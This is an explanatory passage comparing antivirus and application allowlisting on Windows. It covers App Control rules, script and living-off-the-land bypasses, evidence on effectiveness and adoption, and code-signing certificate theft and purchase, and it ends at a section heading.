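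Behavioural detection watches a running program for actions typical of malware, such as rapidly encrypting a user's documents, and stops the program or undoes its changes. It works however the malware's author has scrambled the file, because the program has to act to do harm. But the malware has already started by the time the product reacts, and some legitimate programs behave in similar ways. A backup program, for example, may also encrypt thousands of files in a few minutes.

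Other laboratories report equally high scores. AV-TEST's *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (2026) reports that eight of 14 consumer products detected every one of more than 12,000 samples in March and April 2026. AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025) gives an average score of 100% for 15 products on 401 samples. Antivirus as a whole still works despite the weaknesses of signatures. Signatures are no longer a sufficient defence on their own, but they still catch a great deal of older malware with few resources.

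These scores are a better guide to common malware than to a determined attacker. A laboratory can only test samples that somebody has already found, and antivirus companies have often found them too. AV-TEST's *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* states that the companies should have known about one of its two sets of samples, which had been on the internet for several days; the other set consists of newer malware. An attacker who tests a program against an antivirus product before using it will send only a version that the product missed, so the product's average score means little for that version. Products also do less well in some harder tests. In September 2026, AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* reported that 11 of 14 products had passed its test of endpoint prevention and response, which simulates multi-stage attacks on company computers.

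## How application allowlisting works and where it leaks

A well-maintained application allowlist blocks malware even when it has been altered to get past antivirus software. But the operating system has to identify each program reliably before running it, and somebody has to update the list as the software changes.

### From a double-click to a decision

Windows includes an application allowlisting tool called App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control. When a user double-clicks a program, App Control first establishes what the file is, using properties such as its hash, its location and its publisher's digital signature. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. App Control then compares the file with the policy in a fixed order, which Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* sets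 out:

1. If a deny rule matches the file, block it.
2. If an allow rule matches it, run it.
3. If the file has a tag from a trusted installer or an earlier reputation check, and the policy accepts such tags, run it.
4. If the policy uses cloud reputation, ask Microsoft's servers about the file, and run it if they rate it safe.
5. Otherwise, block it.

The last step makes this a default-deny policy. App Control also checks libraries, files of shared code that a program loads as it runs, so an approved application can fail because one of its libraries isn't on the list.

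Checking every file against a long policy takes time, so App Control stores the result with the file and reuses it until the policy changes. Limiting reuse this way addresses most of Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to remembered permissions.

### Ways to identify a program

Sedgewick and colleagues compare five properties that an allowlist can use to recognise a program. They differ in how easily an intruder can exploit them and in how much work they cause when the program changes:

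| Property | What an intruder could exploit | Work after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Path (the folder) | any harmful file placed in the folder runs | usually none |
| Filename | a harmful file can have the same name | usually none |
| File size | a harmful file can have the same length | a new entry if the size changes |
| Publisher | the publisher's other programs and old, flawed versions also run | none, unless the publisher changes its key |
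| Hash | old, flawed versions run until someone removes their hashes | a new entry for every changed file |

Sedgewick and colleagues advise against relying on file names or sizes alone. They consider a combination of publisher and hash the most accurate, but warn that it can take a lot of work to maintain. Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker*, about an older Windows allowlisting tool, describes publisher rules as easier to maintain than hash rules and more secure than path rules. Publisher rules don't work for programs without a digital signature, which include many that companies write for their own use.

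### One update under three rules

Suppose that an office uses an accounting program called Ledger, which sits in its own folder under Program Files. Version 5.1 has a flaw that could let an intruder take control of the program, and the publisher releases version 5.2 to fix it. Before the update, the administrator could have approved Ledger with a path rule for its folder, a hash rule for the 5.1 file, or a publisher rule for everything the company signs. Each rule gives different results once the update arrives:

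| File that tries to start | Path rule | Hash rule | Publisher rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5.2, in Ledger's folder | runs | blocked | runs |
| An old copy of 5.1, in the user's Downloads folder | blocked | runs | runs |
| Another program from the same company, in Downloads | blocked | blocked | runs |
| An unknown program that someone has put in Ledger's folder | runs | blocked | blocked |

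Under the hash rule, the accounts department can't open Ledger until the administrator adds the new hash. The administrator should also remove the old hash once every computer has the update, because an intruder could otherwise bring in a copy of 5.1 and exploit the flaw. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument from mistakes implies that people will forget to remove the old hash, because nobody notices that it is still there, whereas staff complain within minutes if the new one is missing.

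Software updates also add to the number of hash rules. Even on a computer with only 30 applications, like Marcus Ranum's, the administrator needs 3,600 new hashes a year if each application has a monthly update that changes ten files.

The publisher rule lets the update run without any work by the administrator, but it also allows the flawed version and the company's other products. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* describes a narrower App Control rule that combines the publisher with a filename and a minimum version number. If the minimum is 5.1, version 5.2 can run immediately, and the administrator can later raise the minimum to 5.2 to block the old version. Any publisher rule also depends on the publisher to protect its signing key from theft.

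The path rule admits a completely unknown program, but it adds less risk than the table suggests if the folder is well protected. To exploit the rule, an intruder must be able to write to Ledger's folder, and by default App Control ignores a path rule if anyone except an administrator can write there. An intruder with administrator rights can usually do worse, such as removing the whole policy, unless the organisation has digitally signed the policy. A carelessly written rule is more dangerous. Microsoft shows how a rule with wildcards, symbols that stand for any text, can match a folder inside a user's downloads as well as the system folder the administrator intended.

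Most organisations mix these methods. In Microsoft's example, an administrator sets up a model server with all the approved software and has App Control generate publisher rules from it. One internal program has no digital signature and rarely changes, so it gets a hash rule. ASD's *Windows Defender application control*, a model design for Australian government computers, combines publisher and path rules.

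### Audit mode and enforcement mode

A new, untested allowlist may block programs that many people need for their work. Most products therefore have an audit mode, which lets every program run and records the ones the policy would have blocked. The administrator reviews the record, adds rules for legitimate programs, and then switches to enforcement mode, which blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow. App Control policies start in audit mode by default.

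Audit mode offers no protection, and its record will include any malware already on the computer. An administrator who approves the whole record approves the malware too. For this reason, Sedgewick and colleagues recommend drawing up the list from a freshly built, unused machine, and Microsoft advises turning on App Control before installing any applications. The record also omits programs that nobody used during the trial, such as one the accounts department opens once a year to file taxes.

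The trial also does not reproduce enforcement exactly. Microsoft lists one check, on components that programs share, that runs only in enforcement mode and is not logged. A program can therefore work throughout the trial and fail once the policy is enforced.

App Control can also return to audit mode by itself. If an administrator has chosen this option and a driver that Windows needs to start fails, App Control stops enforcing the policy so that the computer can start, which means the allowlist fails open. App Control has also failed closed by accident. According to Microsoft's documentation, before an update in April 2024, a computer with more than 32 active policies crashed.

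### Trusted installers and cloud reputation

Large organisations may have hundreds of applications, and few have the resources to write and update rules for every one. App Control has two ways to approve programs without a separate rule for each.

The first is a managed installer, a program whose installations App Control trusts. Microsoft's *Manage approved apps for Windows devices with App Control for Business policy* describes the one in Intune, a service companies use to manage their computers. Intune tags each application it installs, and App Control allows tagged applications to run. When a company distributes an application through Intune, it therefore also approves the application to run. Applications already on the computer when the company starts using the installer don't get a tag, so they need their own rules. Existing tags remain if the company later stops using the installer.

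A managed installer saves a lot of work, but an intruder who takes it over can approve anything. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that such a compromise can spread to every computer that trusts the installer. Leaving a legitimate updater off the allowlist blocks the security patches it delivers.

The other method is cloud reputation. When App Control finds a file that no rule or managed installer covers, it can send the file's hash and signing details to Microsoft's Intelligent Security Graph. Microsoft describes this as a machine-learning service that classifies files as known good, known bad or unknown, using data from Windows computers around the world. App Control lets the file run only if the service classifies it as known good. Microsoft Defender Antivirus uses the same data, so the two tools can have the same information about a new file but treat it differently because their defaults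 differ.

The service's predictions are less dependable than explicit rules because it reprocesses its data every 24 hours, so its verdict on a file can change, and it may not recognise legitimate software that few people use. Microsoft advises companies to write explicit rules for programs they can't do without. Relying on reputation can also approve too many files. The files an installer writes inherit its good reputation, and if the installer opens the new application when it finishes, any files the application writes during that first run are approved as well.

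With enough of these shortcuts, an allowlist can become very permissive. Microsoft illustrates its recommended starter policy with an invented healthcare company whose staff are used to choosing their own software. The policy allows Windows and anything that has a digital signature from a publicly trusted source, has a good reputation, comes from a managed installer, or is in certain protected folders. This is still default-deny, since a file that meets none of these conditions can't run, but it would allow most of the world's commercial software. Microsoft recommends it on the grounds that organisations new to App Control tend to succeed if they start with a loose policy and tighten it later.

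### Home computers and phones

Smart App Control is a version of the same technology for home users, who have no administrator to write rules. It allows programs with a publicly trusted digital signature, and unsigned ones that Microsoft's service predicts are safe. It always blocks programs Microsoft has found unsafe. According to Microsoft, it also blocks unknown scripts and macros from the web. It is off on company-managed computers.

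Smart App Control doesn't let a home user make an exception for one program. Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions* says the user can either turn the whole feature off or ask the developer to sign the program. Turning the feature back on used to require a clean installation of Windows, but Joe Lurie of Microsoft explained that an update in April 2026 removed this restriction from the current version of Windows 11. Users can now turn the protection off briefly to run a blocked program, which is more convenient but also makes it easier for a fraudster to talk them into doing so.

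On an iPhone, the manufacturer controls the list. In most countries, the owner can ordinarily install apps only from Apple's App Store. Developers submit each update to Apple, which reviews and signs it, so the owner never has to add a hash or choose a publisher. But the owner can't overrule Apple, whereas the owner of a Windows computer can turn off Smart App Control. Most Android phones are closer to Windows, since their owners can choose to allow apps from other sources.

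A public app store is a very long allowlist. It keeps out apps that nobody has reviewed, but it doesn't limit a phone to the few apps its owner needs, as Ranum's argument would require. A company can get closer to that limit by running its own store with only the apps it has approved. Sedgewick and colleagues note that this is also less work than configuring thousands of phones separately, because the company approves each app once.

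Reviewers decide what to approve partly by checking software against lists of what is bad. Apple says its App Store review, and its separate checks on Mac software sold elsewhere, are meant to ensure that apps contain no known malware. New malware that reviewers fail to recognise can therefore get onto the allowlist.

### Programs that take instructions as data

The main leak in application allowlisting is that an approved program can carry out instructions from outside itself. An interpreter, for example, is a program that carries out the instructions in a text file called a script. Suppose someone writes a program that deletes every document on a computer. As an ordinary program file, it would need its own place on the allowlist, but as a script it can run through an interpreter that is already on the list. When the interpreter starts, the operating system correctly identifies it by its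 hash as an approved file and lets it run, but does not check the script.

Approving a program means approving whatever anyone can get it to do. A calculator can do very little, but an interpreter for a general-purpose language can do anything the user's permissions allow. Web browsers and office software also contain interpreters. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* states that AppLocker cannot control Office macros, and that it controls only whether a program starts, not what it does afterwards.

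App Control tries to close this gap by having interpreters check scripts against the policy. For example, PowerShell, the scripting tool that administrators use to manage Windows, runs approved scripts with its full powers and, according to Microsoft, runs the rest in a restricted mode. This mode removes some of the more dangerous functions, such as connecting to other PowerShell sessions on the same computer. Unapproved scripts can still do simple jobs, which is less disruptive than a complete ban.

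This protection depends on each interpreter checking the policy. The operating system can refuse to load a program file, but it treats a script like any other file that a program reads. An interpreter that never checks the policy will run any script. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* warns that even when an interpreter does check, Windows may log a script as blocked although the interpreter has not completely stopped it. An administrator who reads only the log would think the policy had worked. Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that every access be checked is therefore much harder to meet for scripts than for program files.

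Flaws in approved programs can also let attackers get around an allowlist. If a document reader has a programming error, a specially made document may be able to insert instructions into the program's memory and make the computer run them. No new program file starts, so the allowlist has nothing to check. Sedgewick and colleagues note that most allowlisting products examine files in storage and do not protect programs in memory.

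### Living off the land

Intruders "live off the land" when they do harm with the legitimate programs already on a computer. Operating systems come with many tools for running scripts, copying files, changing settings and managing other computers over a network. Administrators need these tools for ordinary work, and an intruder can use them for much the same operations, so the intruder doesn't need to bring in a program that the allowlist would block.

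The better an allowlist is at keeping out new programs, the more reason an intruder has to use those already installed, though these tools are just as available on a computer without an allowlist. Broad publisher rules also leave many tools available. One of App Control's ready-made policies allows all Microsoft-signed software, including tools that most office workers will never open.

Microsoft's response is a blocklist of legitimate programs, many of them its own, that an intruder could use to get around App Control. The contents of Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* now list the page as "Applications that can bypass App Control and how to block them". BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) reports that Microsoft compiled the list with help from the security community. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) urged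 administrators to test and apply the rules for any programs they weren't using. ASD's model design also includes the rules.

Because App Control checks deny rules first, a policy can allow everything from Microsoft and still block one Microsoft tool. Sometimes only a tool's old versions are vulnerable and need to be blocked. Microsoft gives the example of BGInfo, which displays a computer's details on its desktop and is safe to allow in its latest version.

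Such a policy applies default-deny to software from unknown publishers, but default-allow with a blocklist to software from Microsoft. The blocklist has the usual weaknesses of listing what is bad, but maintaining it is a far smaller task than an antivirus company's. Microsoft has to examine a limited number of legitimate programs, and an intruder can't create new ones with Microsoft's digital signature by altering a few bytes.

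Windows takes the same approach to drivers. Because drivers run in the kernel, a flaw in one can give an intruder control of the whole computer, even if a reputable company wrote and signed it. Windows therefore blocks a list of vulnerable drivers by default.

An organisation could avoid much of this by approving only the individual programs it needs and leaving out the dangerous tools. But software developers and administrators use interpreters all day, so Microsoft recommends blocking the programs on its blocklist unless the organisation needs them. As a result, the people who depend most on these tools get the least protection from the blocklist.

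## How well application allowlisting stops malware

Nobody has run a large trial to measure how much malware application allowlisting stops in ordinary use. Most of the evidence consists of small experiments and judgements about past attacks, and some of it comes from companies that sell allowlisting products.

### The Australian 85% claim

The best-known figure comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012). ASD responds to intrusions into Australian government networks. It stated that in at least 85% of the intrusions it handled in 2011, the intruders used unsophisticated techniques that four measures would have mitigated "as a package":

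1. application allowlisting
2. patching applications
3. patching operating systems
4. giving fewer people administrator privileges

ASD made this judgement by looking back at intrusions and assessing whether the measures would have hindered them. It did not introduce the measures on some networks and compare them with others. The judgement also doesn't account for the possibility that an intruder blocked by an allowlist would try another method. And "mitigated" can mean less than "prevented", because restricting administrator privileges mainly makes it harder for an intruder to spread.

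The 85% also can't be credited to allowlisting alone, because it is a figure for the whole package. Suppose an intruder emails a document that exploits a flaw in an old PDF reader. The document installs a spying program, which then uses the victim's administrator privileges to spread. A patch would have stopped the first step, an allowlist the second, and tighter privileges the third. If 85 of 100 intrusions worked like this, allowlisting would have disrupted all 85, but it would have added nothing on a fully patched network. The package would also score 85% if 45 of the 85 intrusions relied on tricking people into opening a new program and the other 40 exploited unpatched flaws without starting any new program. In that case, allowlisting would have stopped only the 45, and patching the other 40.

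ASD's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014) repeated the figure without new data, but applied it to the intrusions ASD "responds to" in general.

An American estimate for allowlisting alone is much lower. ICS-CERT, the US government team that handled attacks on the computers that run factories and power plants, judged that allowlisting would have mitigated 38% of the incidents reported to it in 2014 and 2015, according to the industrial security blog Chemical Facility Security News (2016). This estimate was also made after the fact. The incidents were of a different kind, so subtracting 38% from 85% would not give the contribution of ASD's other three measures.

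### ASD's ranking of 35 measures

ASD's 2014 document also ranks 35 measures by their effectiveness against targeted intrusions and rates what each one costs. Allowlisting came first, as it had in 2012. These are some of the ratings:

| Rank | Measure | Effectiveness | User resistance | Upfront cost | Maintenance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application allowlisting | essential | medium | high | medium |
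| 2 | Patching applications | essential | low | high | high |
| 4 | Restricting administrator privileges | essential | medium | medium | low |
| 19 | Allowlist of web domains | excellent | high | high | medium |
| 22 | Antivirus using heuristics and reputation | good | low | low | low |
| 30 | Signature antivirus | good | low | low | low |
| 34 | Blocklist of web domains and addresses | average | low | low | high |

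Application allowlisting was the only measure that ASD credited, without qualification, with helping at every stage: detecting an intrusion, preventing harmful code from running, and containing both the intruder's spread and the theft of data. ASD also ranked two measures for web domains that do much the same job under opposite defaults. It placed the allowlist 15 ranks above the blocklist but expected users to resist the allowlist far more.

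The ranking is an informed opinion, based on ASD's work responding to intrusions and testing the defences of government agencies. But ranks do not show how much better one measure is than another. They also apply only to targeted intrusions, and antivirus would probably rank higher against common malware. Antivirus was also one of the cheapest measures on the list, so a small firm could reasonably buy it first even if it accepted ASD's order.

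### Experiments with real attacks

*Application Whitelisting*, a paper that a security practitioner wrote in about 2010 for a professional certification, compares the results of attacking a Windows machine with and without Bit9 Parity, an allowlisting product.

Parity blocked a fake antivirus program, two harmful libraries loaded through a PowerPoint file, and a program that a photographer's hacked blog downloaded without the visitor's knowledge. Only 25.6% of the antivirus scanners that checked the last program recognised it.

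Other attacks succeeded. One web page took control of the browser and displayed a message asking for the user's password, which then went to the attacker. Parity had no effect because the attack used only the approved browser. Another attack exploited an unpatched flaw in Windows itself and gave the attacker control of the machine. The attacker could then do most of what the attack tool offered, but Parity blocked any uploaded program that wasn't on the allowlist. The author chose a handful of attacks to illustrate different methods, so the results don't show what share of attacks an allowlist would stop.

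The paper also describes a case that investigators from the security company Mandiant presented. An intruder was already inside a company's network when the company put allowlisting on its domain controllers, the servers that hold everyone's password data. The intruder copied a password-stealing tool onto one of them, tried and failed to run it in two ways, and then failed to disable the allowlisting. Next the intruder targeted the system that distributed software to the domain controllers, and finally the server that managed the allowlist. The company had to extend its defences to both. Retrospective estimates such as ASD's don't account for this kind of adaptation.

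In *Prevention of Ransomware Execution in Enterprise Environment on Windows OS* (2018), Turaev, Zavarsky and Swar tested three allowlisting products on virtual machines against ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. They judged the products effective and promising. This is encouraging but not surprising, since a test with malware that isn't on the allowlist mainly confirms that the products work as designed.

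### Six weeks on 38 laptops

These experiments don't show whether people can work with an allowlist every day. Gates, Li and colleagues at Purdue University studied this in *CodeShield* (2012). They observed that most malware attacks put a new program on the computer at an early stage and run it, so their system blocks all code from outside that the user hasn't asked for. Each computer has its own allowlist, and its user makes the security decisions, so no administrator is needed. After 38 people had run CodeShield on their laptops for six weeks, the researchers concluded that the design was usable.

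The trial was too small to measure protection in daily use. In the Montreal antivirus trial, the antivirus missed threats on 10 of 50 laptops in four months, or about 17 weeks. At the same rate, the number of affected laptops among 38 over six weeks would be

38 × (10/50) × (6/17) ≈ 2.7

If we count only the one laptop with definite malware, the expected number falls to about 0.3. So even if CodeShield had no effect, the 38 participants would most likely have met no serious malware that antivirus would have missed.

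Six weeks is also a short time for judging convenience, since users may not do rare tasks such as setting up a new printer. A personal allowlist depends on its owner's decisions, too. Fake antivirus programs work by persuading people that they want them, so an owner who is convinced may approve one.

### Checking an allowlist against the attacks of 2025

The highest recent figure comes from AppControl.AI, a company that sells allowlisting software. In *Every Microsoft DfE 2025 Attack Campaign Blocked*, Oppalfens (2026) started with all 231 reports that Microsoft's analysts published in 2025 through Defender for Endpoint, its security product for organisations. He excluded reports that concerned other platforms, involved no code running on Windows computers, or had too little technical detail, which left 100. Of these, 33 described attack campaigns, meaning coordinated attacks Microsoft had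 observed. For each report, he worked out whether Windows allowlisting would have broken the chain of events.

The answer depended on what the allowlist covered. On workstations, the results were:

| What the allowlist covers | Threats stopped | Threats that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, libraries and scripts | 100% | 0 |
| Programs and libraries | 89% | 11 |
| Programs and scripts | 89% | 11 |
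| Programs only | 78% | 22 |

Allowlisting that did not cover scripts would have let through nine of the 33 attack campaigns (27%), and allowlisting that did not cover libraries would have let through four. On servers, six of the 100 threats, none of them attack campaigns, could do harm even with full coverage because they exploited flaws in approved programs already running with high privileges.

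Oppalfens concludes that even attacks that live off the land need to run some unapproved code at some point. This may be true of the attacks Microsoft described, but many of the targets probably had no strict allowlist, so the intruders had little reason to avoid new code. The Mandiant case suggests that some of them would have looked for another way in if a strict allowlist had blocked new code.

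Nobody ran the attacks against a computer for this analysis, and the author's employer benefits from a high score. The analysis also assumes a complete and strictly enforced allowlist, whereas real ones often contain broad rules and old exceptions. The 100% applies only to attacks that run code on Windows, not, for example, to a thief logging in to a cloud service with a stolen password. The analysis does not count legitimate programs that the allowlist would wrongly block, so a computer that refused to run anything would have scored 100% too.

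The comparison between the four rows is more useful than the top score because one person applied the same method to each. It supports the advice to control scripts and libraries as well as programs, even if the true percentages are lower.

### Laboratory tests alongside antivirus

Antivirus laboratories have occasionally tested PC Matic, an allowlisting product, in the same way as ordinary antivirus software. Its maker, formerly called PC Pitstop, writes one allowlist for all its customers. AV-Comparatives (2017) tested it and several competitors against 1,000 samples of ransomware and 4,000 of other malware. None of the samples had yet appeared on VirusTotal, a website where antivirus companies share files, so the test was harder than one with well-known malware.

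| Product | Ransomware stopped | Other malware stopped |
|---|---|---|
| PC Pitstop (allowlist) | 100% | 100% |
| Avira, Bitdefender, ESET and Kaspersky | 100% | 100% |
| AVG | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| McAfee | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Malwarebytes | 83.2% | 95.0% |

The allowlist got the highest possible score, but so did four antivirus products. The test therefore gives no evidence that an allowlist stops more malware than good antivirus does. An allowlist might still stop more if attackers had tuned their malware to get past those four products.

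PC Matic's maker commissioned the test. On its own website, PC Matic reproduces a critic's complaint that it also chose the competitors and that the test found a record number of false positives, meaning harmless programs wrongly blocked. The company confirms that it has commissioned tests. It defends itself with a different test, by the laboratory Virus Bulletin, in which it wrongly flagged 2,174 of 850,000 harmless files, which it presents as 99.7% accuracy.

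A wrong-deny rate of 0.26% is small for one person, but in an organisation whose staff try to start 12,000 new programs a year, it would mean about 31 wrong denies. The number would probably be higher if the staff use programs the organisation wrote itself.

AV-TEST has also included PC Matic in its regular tests of consumer products. PC Matic reports that in one round its product blocked every threat but lost marks for usability because of false positives. AV-TEST gave the product a 2022 award for using few system resources. All these tests concern a ready-made allowlist for consumers, so they provide little evidence about the allowlists that organisations write for themselves, which can be much stricter or looser.

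### How many organisations use it

Even a very effective allowlist protects only organisations that adopt it and keep it strict. Australia publishes unusually detailed figures on how many do. In 2017 ASD expanded its four measures into the Essential Eight, adding regular backups, limits on Microsoft Office macros, safer application settings, and multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two proofs of identity to log in. ASD grades an organisation on each measure from Maturity Level 0 to 3. Since July 2022, government departments and many other federal bodies have had to reach Level 2 on all eight.

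ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports how many federal bodies had reached Level 2 or higher:

| Financial year | Application control | All eight measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57% | 25% |
| 2023–24 | 36% | 15% |
| 2024–25 | 48% | 22% |

ASD made Level 2 stricter in November 2023, so the fall in 2023–24 doesn't mean that a fifth of the bodies removed their allowlists. Organisations now had to review their allowlist rules every year and apply Microsoft's blocklist of legitimate programs that intruders can misuse, which only Level 3 had required before. ASD made the change because more intruders were living off the land, and because of weaknesses it had found when it examined organisations' allowlists. Some of the 57% therefore had an allowlist but didn't review it each year or didn't block those programs.

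The figures come from a survey in which 94% of the bodies took part and graded themselves. ASD assessed only seven bodies in detail that year, so most of the answers went unchecked. Fifty-nine percent of bodies reported that old equipment had affected their ability to carry out the Essential Eight.

Adoption is probably much lower among smaller private organisations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes, in a model of cyber risk, that allowlisting is rare in small and medium-sized firms and that few of them restrict PowerShell or remove interpreters they don't need. This assumption does not come from a survey.

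In June 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) began consulting on the Essentials, a new series of guides meant to replace the Essential Eight, starting with one for office computer systems. Chris Horlyck, an ASD official, explained in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* that the Essential Eight dates from a time when most organisations ran their own servers, and its rules don't fit cloud services well. He also accepted a long-standing complaint that organisations could appear to go backwards when their security hadn't got worse, because ASD kept adding requirements to the existing levels. The new guides will focus more on the result a measure should achieve and less on particular technologies. Horlyck expected ASD to start phasing out the Essential Eight in about a year and retire it in two, but said organisations' existing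 work would remain relevant.

### What a fair comparison with antivirus would require

A fair comparison would test the two approaches against the same threats on the same kinds of machine. The simplest method is to randomly assign some computers to antivirus alone and others to antivirus with an allowlist, since few organisations would give up antivirus altogether. Random assignment matters because organisations that choose allowlisting probably also patch faster and employ more security staff, which could reduce infections too. ASD could compare its survey answers with its incident records, but the result would be hard to interpret because only 35% of federal bodies say they report at least half of their incidents to ASD, and better-run bodies may detect and report more.

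Lalonde Lévesque and Fernandez, in *Computer Security Clinical Trials*, argue that computer security needs to learn the true value of its technologies, and they draw on the Montreal trial as a pilot. A trial that could detect a difference in serious infections would have to be much larger. Suppose that 2% of computers with antivirus catch serious malware in four months, as one laptop in 50 did in Montreal, and that adding an allowlist cuts this to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need about

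7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.015² ≈ 860 computers

The trial would also have to count wrong denies, because they can reverse the result. Suppose that 1,000 computers with antivirus suffer 20 serious infections a year, and that an allowlist reduces this to five. If each infection costs $10,000, the allowlist saves $150,000. But if it also wrongly refuses 12 programs a year on each computer, at $20 each, those refusals cost $240,000 and the organisation loses $90,000 overall. With only two wrong denies a year per computer, the refusals cost $40,000 and the organisation saves $110,000. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2025) notes that no antivirus product is immune to false alarms, so the trial would have to count them in both groups.

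Allowlisting can slow work even when requests are approved, because staff have to wait for the approval. Norman and Koehler (2017), in *Cyber Defense as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated a government agency whose staff need different software as their tasks change and must ask one of two central offices to approve it. They ran the simulation 6,144 times under varying conditions, each time covering about seven years. Allowlisting generally made the agency slower to adapt, but the slowdown was smaller when each office served fewer computers or handled requests faster. The simulation measured queues and missing software, not infections, so it doesn't show how well allowlisting stops malware.

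Some organisations never get allowlisting working widely enough to measure its effects. On a mailing list for university security staff in 2017, Chad Tracy of Colby College wrote that the college had licences for an allowlisting product on 300 computers but had got it working on only about 70. In reply, Shen (2017) complained in *Endpoint Protection* that the same product had blocked unsigned scripts and libraries from Microsoft. A fair trial would have to include computers in the allowlisting group even if the product never worked on them, because failed installations are part of what an organisation gets when it chooses allowlisting.

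No published study appears to have made this comparison. The laboratory tests of PC Matic come closest, since they ran the same malware against every product and counted files wrongly blocked. However, they used prepared collections of files instead of people's everyday work.

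## Trusting the publisher: digital signatures and stolen certificates

With publisher rules, administrators don't have to approve new hashes after every update, but nobody judges each new file. A publisher rule checks who signed a program, not whether the program is safe, and it misidentifies the signer if somebody else signs it with the publisher's key.

### How code signing works

Suppose that the company behind Ledger, the accounting program from the earlier example, is about to release version 5.2. On Windows it would sign the program in roughly the way that Kim, Kwon and Dumitras describe in *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study of malware with digital signatures:

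1. The company generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Only the private key can produce the company's digital signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.
2. The company sends its public key to a certificate authority, a business that verifies publishers' identities. The authority issues a certificate, which states the company's name, its public key and an expiry date, and signs the certificate with its own key.
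3. The company calculates the hash of version 5.2 and signs the hash with its private key.
4. A timestamping authority adds the date and signs the result.
5. A customer's computer calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. The computer also checks that the certificate leads back to an authority that Windows trusts, and that the authority has not revoked it.

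Certificates usually last between one and three years, but people often use a program for longer. A timestamp shows that the company signed the program while its certificate was valid, so Windows still accepts the program after the certificate expires. Windows also keeps accepting timestamped malware, unless the authority revokes the certificate.

A revocation takes effect from a date that the authority chooses, and programs with earlier timestamps stay valid. Suppose that the company signed version 5.1 in January and version 5.2 in April, and that in June it discovers that a thief copied its key and signed malware on 10 March. The result depends on the date:

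| Revocation takes effect from | Version 5.1 (January) | Malware (March) | Version 5.2 (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the day of issue | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 1 March | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| 1 June | accepted | accepted | accepted |

No revocation date would block the malware and keep both versions of Ledger valid. If the certificate is revoked from 1 March, customers can run the flawed version 5.1 but not the repaired version 5.2, until the company signs 5.2 again with a new certificate. The choice is easier when no honest users rely on the certificate. Rogue Authority's *A signed PDF viewer that quietly takes orders* (2026), an analysis by the AI model Claude, describes a PDF viewer with a hidden backdoor. The certificate authority Sectigo revoked the viewer's certificate from the day it was issued, which invalidated every signature made with it.

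Revocation is a blocklist, since a certificate is trusted until someone reports it and the certificate authority lists it as revoked. Publisher rules therefore have some of the weaknesses of blocklists.

### Stolen certificates and bought ones

Kim, Kwon and Dumitras studied how malware authors obtain valid digital signatures. They started with records of malicious files that Symantec's antivirus had detected on customers' computers, looked up the signed files on VirusTotal, and kept only the 325 that at least 20 antivirus products flagged as malicious.

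Of these, 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. If a certificate had signed both harmless programs and malware, the researchers generally inferred that someone had stolen a real publisher's key. If it had signed only malware, they looked for signs that an authority had issued it to an impostor or a shell company. They concluded that 72 certificates were stolen and that 27 had gone to impostors or shell companies. They wrote to publishers whose keys seemed to be stolen. Eight replied, and five of those hadn't known about the abuse. One explained that every developer had access to the machines that held its keys.

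The other 136 files had faulty signatures, mostly copied from other programs. A copied signature doesn't match the new file's hash, so copying it should achieve nothing. But when the researchers copied old signatures onto five pieces of ransomware, 34 antivirus products that had detected the unsigned versions missed at least one of the ten resulting files.

A year later, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, presented evidence that most malware authors now bought their certificates. They searched 28 internet forums and found four main sellers. In 2017 an ordinary certificate cost $350 to $500, and one with extended validation, for which the authority checks the applicant more thoroughly, cost up to $3,000. One seller opened an online shop that showed how many certificates were in stock. The researchers recorded the number every five minutes for 104 days and counted 41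 sales, worth $16,150.

They also collected 14,221 correctly signed malware files, which used 1,163 certificates. Among the certificates they could date, about 45% had signed malware within a month of being issued. A thief would rarely come across so many new keys, so the researchers inferred that most of the certificates came from sellers who had applied for them under false identities. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They could link only five certificates to the shop, and at 12 sales a month it could have supplied only about 7% of the 1,163 during the seven months of malware collection.

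The trade also casts doubt on the 2017 study's test for stolen certificates. SmartScreen, a Windows feature that warns people about unfamiliar downloads, raises a certificate's reputation once enough people have installed programs signed with it. The shop said this took 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless files, and another seller charged $800 instead of $400 for a certificate that already had a good reputation. A bought certificate with this history has signed both harmless programs and malware, so it would look stolen under the study's test.

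Whether malware authors steal or buy certificates affects which rule to choose. A rule that names Ledger's publisher blocks malware signed with a certificate in any other name. It fails if somebody steals that publisher's key or obtains a certificate in its name. In 2001, an impostor got the certificate authority VeriSign to issue two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation". A rule that accepts every publicly trusted certificate, as Smart App Control's does, is much weaker, because a criminal can use a certificate in anyone's name.

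### Slow and missing revocations

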